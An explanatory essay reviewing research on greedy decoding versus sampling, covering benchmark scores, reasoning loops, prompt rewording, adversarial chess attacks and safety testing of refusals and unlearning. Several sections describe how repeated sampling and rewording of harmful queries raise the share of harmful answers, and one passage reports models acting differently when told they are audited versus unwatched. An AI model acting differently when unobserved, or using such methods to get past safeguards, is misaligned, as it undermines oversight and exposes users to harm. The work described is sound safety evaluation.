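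The reply works best when the inputs are few enough to list. With open-ended prompts, a test on one wording does not guarantee the result on another, however repeatable the system is, as the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 illustrates. The engineer Vivek Haldar argues in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and that clear specifications, tests and feedback loops can make systems built on language models reliable too. This argument is most convincing for code, where a program can run the output and reject what fails. A filter that rejects every unacceptable output reduces the probability of returning one to zero, whether or not the model samples, but the filter also needs a specification to recognise such outputs.

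## Experiments that vary the decoding rule or the prompt

Greedy decoding can answer the sceptics only if the single text it returns for each prompt is good enough to use, and if the output stays acceptable when the prompt is reworded. Both conditions depend on which tokens a particular model ranks first and by how much, so theory leaves them open. Researchers have mostly tested them separately, changing the decoding rule in some experiments and the prompt in others.

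### When the most probable text is a bad one

In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the generic, repetitive text that language models tend to produce under beam search or low-temperature sampling. Wang and colleagues explain that part of the reason is that people often choose words to which a model assigns low probability, whereas a rule that always selects probable continuations produces predictable text. Deterministic methods can reduce repetition. Contrastive search, for example, penalises sequences of tokens that have already appeared, and takes about as much computation as beam search.

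The same year, Stahlberg and Byrne ran an exact search on machine translation models, which always finds the output with the highest probability, and found that this output was often empty. Suppose each token of a good twenty-token translation has a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. The empty translation is a single end-of-text token, so if the model gives that token a probability of 0.001 at the start, it is the more probable output. Greedy decoding would not stop there, because the first word of the good translation is 700 times as probable. In a case like this, a decoder gives a usable translation only because it misses the most probable output, while an exact search would return the empty one.

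### Accuracy on standard tests

Later models do well under greedy decoding on many tasks. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling on seven benchmarks, using GPT-4-Turbo and six open models of 6 to 34 billion parameters. For sampling, they drew 16 to 128 answers to each question from the unmodified distribution and averaged the scores. Each cell in the table below gives the greedy score first and the sampled average second.

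| Model | Programming (HumanEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 / 84.1 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 49.6 / 50.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6 / 49.3 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 34.9 / 35.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 26.8 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7 / 48.2 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 18.2 / 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 / 25.9 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 15.4 / 13.0 |

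Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling in every programming and mathematics comparison. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests, sampling scored slightly higher for six of the seven models. On multiple-choice questions, the two methods never differed by more than three points.

When a question has one right answer, greedy decoding tends to score higher than sampling, for the same reason as in the refusal example with the wider margin. A model that usually favours the right answer scores higher if it always gives the answer it favours. Sampling scores higher on questions where the model favours a wrong answer.

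Much of the gap in programming probably comes from the sampling settings. Song and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 with no truncation, unlike most deployed systems, and one improbable token can break a program. Greedy decoding beats pure sampling on such tasks, but a well-tuned sampler might come much closer.

Sampling also made scores vary from run to run. Across 128 sampled passes through the 164 programming tasks, the best and worst scores differed by 11 points for GPT-4-Turbo and by 27.5 for one of the Yi models. Larger models did not consistently vary less. The decoding rule could also change which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but lost under sampling (16.1 to 18.4).

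One of the main reasons to draw several samples is to choose among them, which averaging the samples leaves out. When Song and colleagues used a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to pick the best of several samples, models of about 8 billion parameters could surpass GPT-4-Turbo on several benchmarks. Greedy decoding can't benefit from this selection because it gives only one answer.

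### Loops in reasoning models

The old problem of repetition has returned in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature, and they looped less often as the temperature rose.

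Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 per cent. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30 per cent, while the larger model that generated its training examples looped in only 4 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13 per cent at the easiest.

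Pipis and colleagues trace one kind of loop to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose that the training examples restart an argument with probability p and otherwise take the correct next step, and that a model cannot tell the correct step from n − 1 alternatives. The best it can do is to give each of the n steps a probability of

(1 − p) / n

while restarting keeps its full probability p. One of their artificial tasks asks a small network to find its way through a graph with five branches, and the training examples restart 30 per cent of the time. A learner that can't distinguish the branches gives each a probability of 0.14, so restarting, at 0.3, becomes the most probable move. Greedy decoding restarts every time, even though the model gives a total probability of 0.7 to moving forward.

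Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because sampling gets a looping model out of the loop without teaching it which branch to take. In the artificial task, raising the temperature shortened the loops but left accuracy near chance in the basic version. In the real models, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

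Developers include this advice in their instructions. Alibaba's guide to its Qwen3 models recommends a temperature of 0.6 for thinking mode and says "DO NOT use greedy decoding", because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse results on complex mathematics and reasoning. Recommended temperatures for reasoning models usually lie between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that some newer services, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the temperature setting altogether.

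Despite these warnings, greedy decoding is still usable for some reasoning tasks. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used it for all the main experiments and then checked two small models at temperature 0.6. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, answered 95.0 per cent of a set of logic questions correctly under greedy decoding and 97.2 per cent under sampling. In both models, accuracy under the two rules differed by no more than seven points. Testing only 60 questions per model could hide a modest difference, but anything like the loops on contest mathematics would have shown up. Together, the warnings and these results suggest that greedy decoding is usable for short, well-defined tasks but risky for long chains of reasoning, where anyone relying on it needs to test for loops first.

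### Rewording the prompt under greedy decoding

Sclar and colleagues (2023) did much to establish that the format of a prompt matters even when its meaning stays the same. Others soon found the same for wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews this work, including a study by Mizrahi and colleagues of 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another study in the review, the best prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat scored more than 45 points higher than the worst, which scored 9.4 per cent. It is unclear whether greedy decoding contributes to such gaps, so tests at temperature zero are more informative here.

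In *EvaLooop*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 13 models on short Python programming tasks. They rewrote each prompt in three ways taken from Sclar and colleagues: entirely in capitals, with labels such as "Task:" and "Test Case:" added, and with wordy extra instructions. None of these changes affects what the program should do, and they report using a temperature of zero throughout.

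Nine of the 13 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, stayed within 2.5 points of their original score on all three rewrites. The share of tasks that deepseek-coder-7b solved fell from 64.6 to 29.1 per cent with capitals and to 1.1 per cent with labels, but hardly changed when extra instructions made the prompt wordy. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score was unaffected by capitals and labels but fell from 76.2 to 54.5 per cent with the extra instructions. Codestral-22B improved by nearly ten points with labels.

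The drop from 64.6 to 1.1 per cent under greedy decoding clearly shows that deterministic output is not necessarily robust. The stable averages can also hide changes in individual tasks. If a rewrite breaks ten programs and fixes ten others, the average stays the same even though twenty tasks have a different result. A guarantee across wordings requires each task to succeed under every wording, and an average score for each wording cannot show whether that happens.

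Since this test had no sampled condition, it can't show whether greedy decoding made the models more fragile. It does suggest that the model matters a great deal, and the prompt may matter too. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) examined 132,000 prompt variants and found that the better-performing prompts also gave less variable results, especially when they used the subject's technical terms and gave explicit instructions. An automated tool that rewrote prompts along these lines cut the variance in code-generation performance by up to 40.7 per cent.

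### Illegal moves in chess

Chess allows a stricter test, because a program can check every move. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small language models on chess games written as sequences of moves. They call a model sound if it selects a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. This is the deterministic definition of robustness, with all legal games as the inputs and legal moves as the acceptable outputs.

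To look for counterexamples, an attacker played White against each model. The attacker made only legal moves and succeeded if the model replied with an illegal one or wrongly declared the game over. The strongest attacker looked one move ahead and chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Each game began from one of 1,000 ten-move openings in the model's training data.

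None of the models was sound under greedy decoding. On ordinary test games, the models with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time, but the strongest attacker beat one of them, trained on 10 million random games, in 97 per cent of games. The same attacker succeeded in about 39 per cent of games against a model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. That model's apparent strength depended on familiar openings, as the attacker's success rate rose to 67, 79 and 86 per cent after random legal openings of 20, 40 and 60 total moves.

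Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attacks with top-k sampling (k = 4) and top-p sampling (p = 0.9). The percentages below are the attackers' success rates against models with standard next-token training.

| Training games | Attacker's moves | Greedy | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | Random legal moves | 67 | 70 | 80 |
| 10 million random games | Strongest attack | 97 | 96 | 98 |
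| 16 million human games | Random legal moves | 11 | 25 | 25 |
| 16 million human games | The model's own preferred legal moves | 29 | 62 | 51 |

Balogh and Jelasity write that every attack succeeded more often with top-k sampling than with greedy decoding, though their table shows a small exception where the greedy rate was already close to 100 per cent. The length of a game helps explain this, since even a 1 per cent chance of sampling an illegal move at each turn produces at least one illegal move in about half of all 70-move games.

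Greedy decoding was therefore safer here but still vulnerable, and an attacker who has beaten a greedy model once can win again by replaying the same moves. Masking out illegal moves, as is done for invalid tokens in JSON, would prevent these failures under all three decoding rules.

### The case for sampling in "Stochastic CHAOS"

Joshi and colleagues argue that sampling makes models more robust to rewording. Their January 2026 experiments used 17 models and four standard classification tasks. Two tasks ask about the relation between two texts, such as whether one follows from the other, a third asks whether two questions mean the same, and the last whether a sentence is positive or negative. For each task they prepared paraphrases, versions with small changes such as synonyms, and rewrites meant to confuse a classifier, all with the correct label unchanged. They then calculated a robustness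 ratio:

R = (average accuracy on the three altered sets) / (accuracy on the original set)

A ratio of one means that rewording the prompt does not reduce performance. Across the four tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.87 to 0.93 with sampling and 0.75 to 0.84 with greedy decoding. Claude scored 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling and 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding, and DeepSeek scored 0.85 to 0.93 and 0.76 to 0.81. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had among the largest differences between the two methods, at 0.10 to 0.17. Sampling usually scored higher, with a few exceptions. On the sentiment task, greedy decoding did slightly better for Mistral-7B, and for Vicuna-7B it scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher.

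The greedy figures also measure the effect of altering the prompts. Greedy decoding kept between about 72% and 87% of its original accuracy. That is a bigger loss than most of the models in the Python test had, perhaps because some of these rewrites were meant to mislead.

The model answered each question once in the greedy condition but ten times in the sampled condition, where the temperature was 0.7, top-p was 0.9, and the most common label counted as its answer. Any difference between the two ratios could therefore come from sampling, voting or both.

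Voting can have a large effect by itself. Suppose there are two labels and each draw has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Ten draws give the right label a majority 85 per cent of the time and a tie another 10 per cent, so a vote with random tie-breaking is right about 90 per cent of the time. If each draw has only a 30 per cent chance, the vote is right about 10 per cent of the time. Voting increases the share of runs that return the model's more likely label, and with enough draws practically every run gives the same answer.

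When the label is the first token a model writes, greedy decoding already picks the favoured label, so a vote over sampled answers only approximates the greedy answer and has little room to beat it. Voting can help much only when the model writes something before the label. Greedy decoding then follows a single line of reasoning, which may end in a mistake even if most of the other likely lines end in the right answer. This is a real weakness, and Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which votes over sampled solutions greatly improved results on school mathematics. The remedy is to combine several answers, which can be done repeatably. A vote over ten answers drawn with ten fixed seeds would be as repeatable as greedy decoding, but would take roughly ten times the computation.

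The ratio can also mislead, because it divides by the same decoding rule's accuracy on the original questions. If greedy decoding scored 90 per cent on the originals and 72 per cent on the altered versions, its ratio would be 0.80. A vote that scored 80 and 70 per cent would have a higher ratio, 0.875, despite being wrong more often on both. Joshi and colleagues chose the ratio to separate robustness from ability, which is reasonable, but a user cares how often the answer to a reworded question is right. The figures also call for some caution, because the paper gives a sampled range of 0.89 to 0.96 for Llama-3 8B but then lists sampled values of 0.80 and 0.86, which fall outside it.

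A second set of claims has the same imbalance. To measure what they call exploration gain, Joshi and colleagues subtract the accuracy of one greedy answer from the accuracy of a vote over several samples. They report that greedy decoding trails methods that draw several samples and select among them by 10 to 30 points, on tasks such as learning to classify from a few examples or writing within set constraints. Such gaps are a good argument for spending more computation on a question. They say little about whether one sampled answer is more reliable than one greedy answer. (The paper also argues that a single greedy run misses harmful outputs that repetition or rewording would uncover, which is a matter for safety testing.)

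The main experiment in *EvaLooop* is more helpful for comparing single answers. Fang and colleagues had each model write a program from a description, summarise the program in words, write a new program from the summary, and so on, until a program failed its tests or the model had completed ten rounds. Each summary is in effect a prompt reworded by the model itself. In one case, o3-mini began with a correct function that checked whether a list contained consecutive integers without duplicates. By the fifth round, the description no longer mentioned duplicates and the function had stopped checking for them.

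Across 13 models and five repetitions, programs survived an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. The ranking of the models also stayed much the same at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, with rank correlations above 0.95. This suggests that, at least in short programming tasks, sampling one answer at a time doesn't noticeably change how well a model handles changes in wording. Individual models could still differ in ways that cancel out in the average.

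Sampling did clearly increase variety in a similar experiment that did not test correctness. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rephrased text 50 times in succession. Sampling produced far more distinct sentences than greedy decoding, while switching between two prompts had a smaller effect. More variety does not necessarily mean more or fewer mistakes, and models also make mistakes under greedy decoding. In the full *EvaLooop* test, which used greedy decoding on 96 models, the share of working programs fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points within ten rounds.

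## Safety tests that repeat the same prompt

An average score suits a tool whose mistakes do little harm, but a safety tester usually worries about rarer events. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times and answers it once has an excellent average, but it has still given someone the answer. A test that uses greedy decoding can easily miss such a case because it produces only one text per prompt. That text may be a refusal even though harmful texts have a small share of the probability, and a system that samples will sometimes return one of them.

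### How rare failures add up

Suppose that a sampled answer to some prompt is harmful with probability p, and that every run makes a fresh, independent draw. One run is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer has a probability p = 0.0001 of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a batch of n = 10,000 is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The expected number of harmful answers is n × p = 1, but about 37 per cent of batches contain none and some contain two or three. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to deployment. A model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully produces one harmful answer a day on average.

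Small sampled tests are not much better than greedy ones at finding failures this rare. A hundred samples would miss a failure with p = 0.0001 about 99 per cent of the time, and one with p = 0.01 about 37 per cent of the time.

Joshi and colleagues describe prompts for which the greedy answer is harmless but 1 to 10 per cent of sampled answers are harmful. At those rates, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten samples is 10 to 65 per cent. They also compare how the model behaves when the prompt says a safety team is auditing it and when the prompt presents it as unwatched. They argue that the difference is often much larger among the rare outputs than in the most likely one, so a tester who uses only greedy decoding could wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same way in both cases.

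The formula applies to one prompt at a time, because an average p across prompts does not show whether the failures are spread out or concentrated. For example, p might average 0.2 over 100 prompts that are each run 49 times. If every prompt has the same 0.2 chance of failing on each run, nearly all 100 will fail at least once, but if 20 prompts always fail and the rest never do, only those 20 will.

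Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that decoding settings affect how many different requests get a harmful answer. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models, drawing 49 answers to each at each of 49 settings. The average share of harmful answers stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose as decoding became more random. Many requests became less likely to get a harmful answer. For others, the probability rose from practically zero to a small positive value, and many of these got at least one harmful answer in 49 tries.

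A test that fails a model if any of n runs goes wrong measures something different from a test of one run. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent for two attacks. The first figure came from the best of 392 outputs per request and the second from a single output. If each output had a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would contain at least one harmful output 98 per cent of the time.

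### Ten thousand answers to each query

Angell and colleagues measured how repeating a prompt affects the results of safety tests. They gave five open models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without disguising the requests. Each model answered each query once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1.0. A separate language model, trained for the purpose, scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one harmful answer.

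| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Repeating the prompts raised the number of failing queries for Llama-3.1-8B from five to about 230. The model had fewer failing queries than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but more once each query had over 1,000 answers.

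The 74 per cent shows that a clean greedy test gives little evidence about whether harmful answers are impossible or just uncommon. It is the share of queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful, so a query with one harmful answer counts as much as a query with 5,000. It doesn't show that a single sampled answer is more dangerous than a greedy one, because it compares 10,000 sampled answers with one greedy answer.

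The exact figures also depend heavily on the model used as a judge, because false alarms add up just as real failures do. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63 per cent of queries. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is some reassurance, because it means that false alarms affected at most about 2 in 100,000 of that model's answers, if they were spread evenly across its queries. But a judge may make more mistakes with one model's answers than with another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful output half the time and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible. They also tested only single questions to models without a separate reasoning stage, so the percentages may not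 carry over to reasoning models or long conversations.

### Estimating a rare risk by reweighting

Sampling ten thousand answers to each of 313 queries produces more than three million answers per model, which is too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They draw answers from an altered, less safe copy of the model that often produces harmful text, and then correct for the alteration.

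Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives text x in response to a query, Q(x) the probability that the less safe copy does, and h(x) be 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if not. The risk they want is the sum of P(x) × h(x) over all texts. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) doesn't change the sum:

risk = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

This is now an average over texts from the less safe copy, so k samples x₁, …, xₖ from that copy give the estimate

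(1/k) × Σᵢ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose that the original answers harmfully with probability 0.0001 and the copy with probability 0.2, and that the ratio P/Q is the same for every harmful text. Each harmful sample then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 100 will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, the original's true probability. With ordinary sampling, there is a 95 per cent chance that 500 answers from the original would include no harmful ones.

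The ratios differ from text to text, and a few very large ones can make the estimate erratic. The copy must therefore resemble the original but still produce harmful texts often. It must also be able to produce every text the original can, because a harmful text with Q(x) = 0 would never enter the average. Angell and colleagues can meet this condition by mixing some of the original's next-token probabilities into the copy's. They choose the copy's settings on a tenth of the queries and use the same copy for all the queries.

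The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for two other faults, flattery of the user and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples most where the fault was rarest. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on a closed service. The smallest estimates lack an independent check, because the comparison left out queries with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples. One published estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹², or about one failure in 200 billion ordinary answers.

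### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, used far fewer repetitions but also varied the temperature. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts from two standard collections. Each model answered each prompt under 20 configurations, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose answers received more than one label.

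| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Some of these changes are mild, such as a refusal that becomes a hedged partial answer. Averaged over the models, 24.9 per cent of prompts changed label across the 20 runs. The share falls to 17.8 per cent if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4 per cent if they count as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the 15 prompts about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. Larsen suggests that models respond inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful at all.

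Greedy decoding, shown in the first column, often gave different answers across the five runs, even though it ignores the seed and should give the same answer each time. Llama's five answers were identical to the last character for 73.4 per cent of prompts, and Qwen 2.5's for only 17.6 per cent. Rounding differences on the graphics processors probably caused the variation.

The judge also added variation, because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and could label the same text differently on different calls. Among prompts where all five answers were identical, it gave those answers different labels on 1 of 643 prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. Judge error therefore accounts for at least 9 of the 81 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 seemed to change its decision.

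The true number could be much higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all of Qwen 2.5's 876 prompts, it would produce about 51 changes by itself. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two out of about 45. This is a rough guide, since answers that repeat exactly may be easier to label than others, but it suggests that the judge may have produced much of the 9 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and little of the 5 per cent for Llama. Larsen could not run the check on the other two models, including the one with the highest figure, so the range of 5 to 12 per cent is a poor estimate of how often the models themselves changed their decisions.

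Larsen also recommends one run per prompt for greedy decoding and more as the temperature rises, with ten if the test mixes temperatures. For Llama, using a different judge, a single greedy run matched the majority label of five runs on 98.7 per cent of prompts. At temperature 1.0 the figure was 90.3 per cent. The advice is good for finding a model's usual decision, but a prompt that gets four refusals and one harmful answer has "refuse" as its majority label, so a test that misses the harmful answer counts as correct. Ten runs are not enough to rule out the rare failures that Angell and colleagues found with thousands.

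Larsen also reports that, on prompts where a model complied at least once in 20 answers, the median expected number of tries before it complied was two. This figure covers only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or about 13 per cent. It leaves out the other 87 per cent, including every prompt on which compliance is rarer than one answer in 20.

Higher temperature did not make the models more compliant on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0 per cent), perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to be useful. This fits the flat averages in the Llama 2 experiment. In both studies, randomness changed which prompts failed and how consistently they failed more than it changed the overall rate.

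### Information that seems forgotten

Repeated sampling also matters for privacy and copyright. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove particular information from a trained model without damaging its other abilities. Developers have mostly checked the result with greedy decoding, which cannot distinguish a model that has lost the information from one that still has it but no longer ranks it first.

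Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten. The researchers then sampled 1,024 answers to each question and counted those containing the relevant keyword. For 38 per cent of the questions, the upper limit on the probability of leaking the keyword was above 10 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. With 1,024 samples, the limit is that high only if the keyword appears in roughly 8 per cent of the answers or more, so the statistical margin explains little of the result.

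Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn the repeated-query formula into a score for unlearning. If a single sampled answer reveals the information with probability p, the score for that question is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k answers does. (Where answers receive graded marks, the score is the expected highest mark among the k.) To estimate it, they draw n = 200 answers, count the number c that leak, and calculate how often a random group of k of them would include a leak:

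1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of the 200 answers leak, one answer picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being a leak, but a random group of 128 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one.

The paper's main test uses facts about 200 invented authors, 20 of whom the model must forget. The table shows the average chance of a leak, in per cent, when sampling at temperature 1.0 without truncation. NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods. RULE-GradDiff, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples from the model during training and adds the leaking answers to the material the model must unlearn.

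| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Trained without the facts | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The second row is a baseline for the others. A model that never saw the facts still answers 62.2 per cent of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries, presumably because many of the answers are guessable. BLUR-NPO scores below that baseline throughout. NPO scores 74.5 per cent at 128 answers, about 12 points above the baseline, and that gap is better evidence of remaining knowledge than the score itself.

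One question in the paper's second test, which uses news articles, is about the new number of Poland's bus route 666 to Hel. Several "unlearned" models produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples, but so did the model trained without the article. A correct answer among many samples may therefore be a guess rather than a sign that the model retained the information. RULE-GradDiff, by contrast, gives the right answer far less often than a model that has to guess, so it may have learned to avoid the answer instead of forgetting it.

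Greedy decoding and sampling again gave similar averages. With NPO, 19 per cent of the questions leaked under greedy decoding, and the average chance of a leak under sampling was 20.5 per cent. But questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked 10.7 per cent of the time under sampling, and those that had leaked did so only 62.4 per cent of the time. A greedy test would have got the overall rate nearly right while passing hundreds of questions that could still leak.

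Scholten and colleagues also sampled 1,024 answers to harmful requests from three older models. In the cases they plot, however, the sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy one.

For the invented authors, truncating with top-p at 0.2 largely stopped leakage from growing with the number of answers, even at temperature 1.0. This would be expected if the forgotten facts survive mainly in tokens that a strict cut-off removes. Scholten and colleagues propose a related remedy, which adds a training penalty to narrow the model's output distribution on the forgotten subject and switches to temperature zero whenever the model is very confident. When Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a version with the penalty, leakage still rose from 24.6 per cent for one answer to 76.4 per cent for 128, so the penalty does not seem to be enough by itself.

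### Services that use only greedy decoding

An operator could respond by never sampling. If every request gets the greedy text, a harmful text with probability 0.0001 never reaches a user unless it is the greedy one. Apart from residual variation, p is then either zero or one for each prompt, and repeating the prompt gains nothing. Llama-3.1-8B would answer five of the 313 queries harmfully instead of about 230, which is a real reduction in risk. Results from 10,000 samples therefore don't describe such a service.

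The five remaining queries would fail every time, though, and the other 308 are safe only in the tested wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 queries, without asking it to make them more effective. For one query, Phi-4's estimated risk was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.19 in the riskiest rewording, about 200,000 times as high. For the same query, the estimated risk rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.0002 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

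Ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern on 100 of the queries. When the riskiest rewording replaced the original, the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer in 100 samples rose from 11 to 61 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 31 per cent for Phi-4 and from 17 to 64 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Very rare false alarms affect rates this high much less than they affect the 10,000-sample results. However, some of the increase may come from changes in meaning. One rewording of a request about a credit-card dispute left out the user's admission that it was a trick, which made the request sound milder.

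These results are only indirect evidence against the greedy reply, because they describe sampled answers. A prompt whose risk rises to 0.28 may well keep a harmless greedy answer, and Angell and colleagues note that greedy decoding would not reveal a large portion of the shifts. But the rewordings show that the margin protecting the greedy answer can shrink enormously without any change in what the user wants. At a risk of 0.45 there may be very little margin left, and users will write far more than 25 versions of a request. The Python test at temperature zero showed that harmless formatting changes can drastically alter greedy output, although it measured correctness, not safety.

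For a greedy service, the repeated-query formula still holds if n counts wordings instead of runs. If one wording in a thousand leads to a harmful greedy answer, a thousand users who phrase the request independently have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer between them. Testing the same wording a thousand times would never reveal this risk.

A tester therefore needs many wordings, chosen without favouring any one model. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) prepares its rewordings in advance and sends the same set to every model. Machine translation and fixed rules produce them, so no language model can refuse to write some of them, as Grok-3 did for four queries about biology. A separate check compares the intent of each rewording with that of the original. The paper concludes that testing one standard wording per request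 understates how much safety depends on phrasing.

The reply also relies on the operator choosing the decoding rule. Operators do choose it in closed services with fixed settings, but many APIs let customers set the temperature, and anyone who downloads an open model can decode it however they like. All five models in the 10,000-sample test are open. The assumption is even weaker for unlearning, because releasing a model's weights also releases any information that remains in them, whichever output is most likely.

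Operators sometimes want to keep sampling, which users may need for varied or creative text. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses greedy decoding for refusals and sampling for all other answers. The system first decodes a few tokens greedily. If the text begins like one of the model's known refusals, the system continues greedily and returns that answer. If not, it discards those tokens and samples an answer from the start.

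The tests covered seven open models, including recent Qwen and Gemma releases, and used 2,650 prompts at a temperature of 2.0, far above the usual settings. Ordinary sampling kept an average of 91.9 per cent of the refusals produced by greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the prompts refused under greedy decoding got at least one coherent answer other than a refusal when sampled ten times. With the greedy check, the average share of refusals kept rose to 98.3 per cent, and the typical delay for other answers grew by only 2.2 to 4.3 per cent.

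Some of the lost refusals were harmless, because the models were supposed to answer about half the prompts. In those cases sampling corrected an excessive refusal, and the check preserves the mistake. The check also doesn't help when the model fails to refuse a wording under greedy decoding. An operator can build the check into its own service, but someone running a downloaded copy of the model can leave it out.

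## Laboratory measurements of variation at temperature zero

The case for a greedy service assumes that repeating a prompt repeats the answer. Larsen's safety tests already cast doubt on this, because open models at temperature zero often worded their answers differently from one run to the next. In the laboratory, researchers can control the prompt, the software and the hardware, and trace where such differences start:

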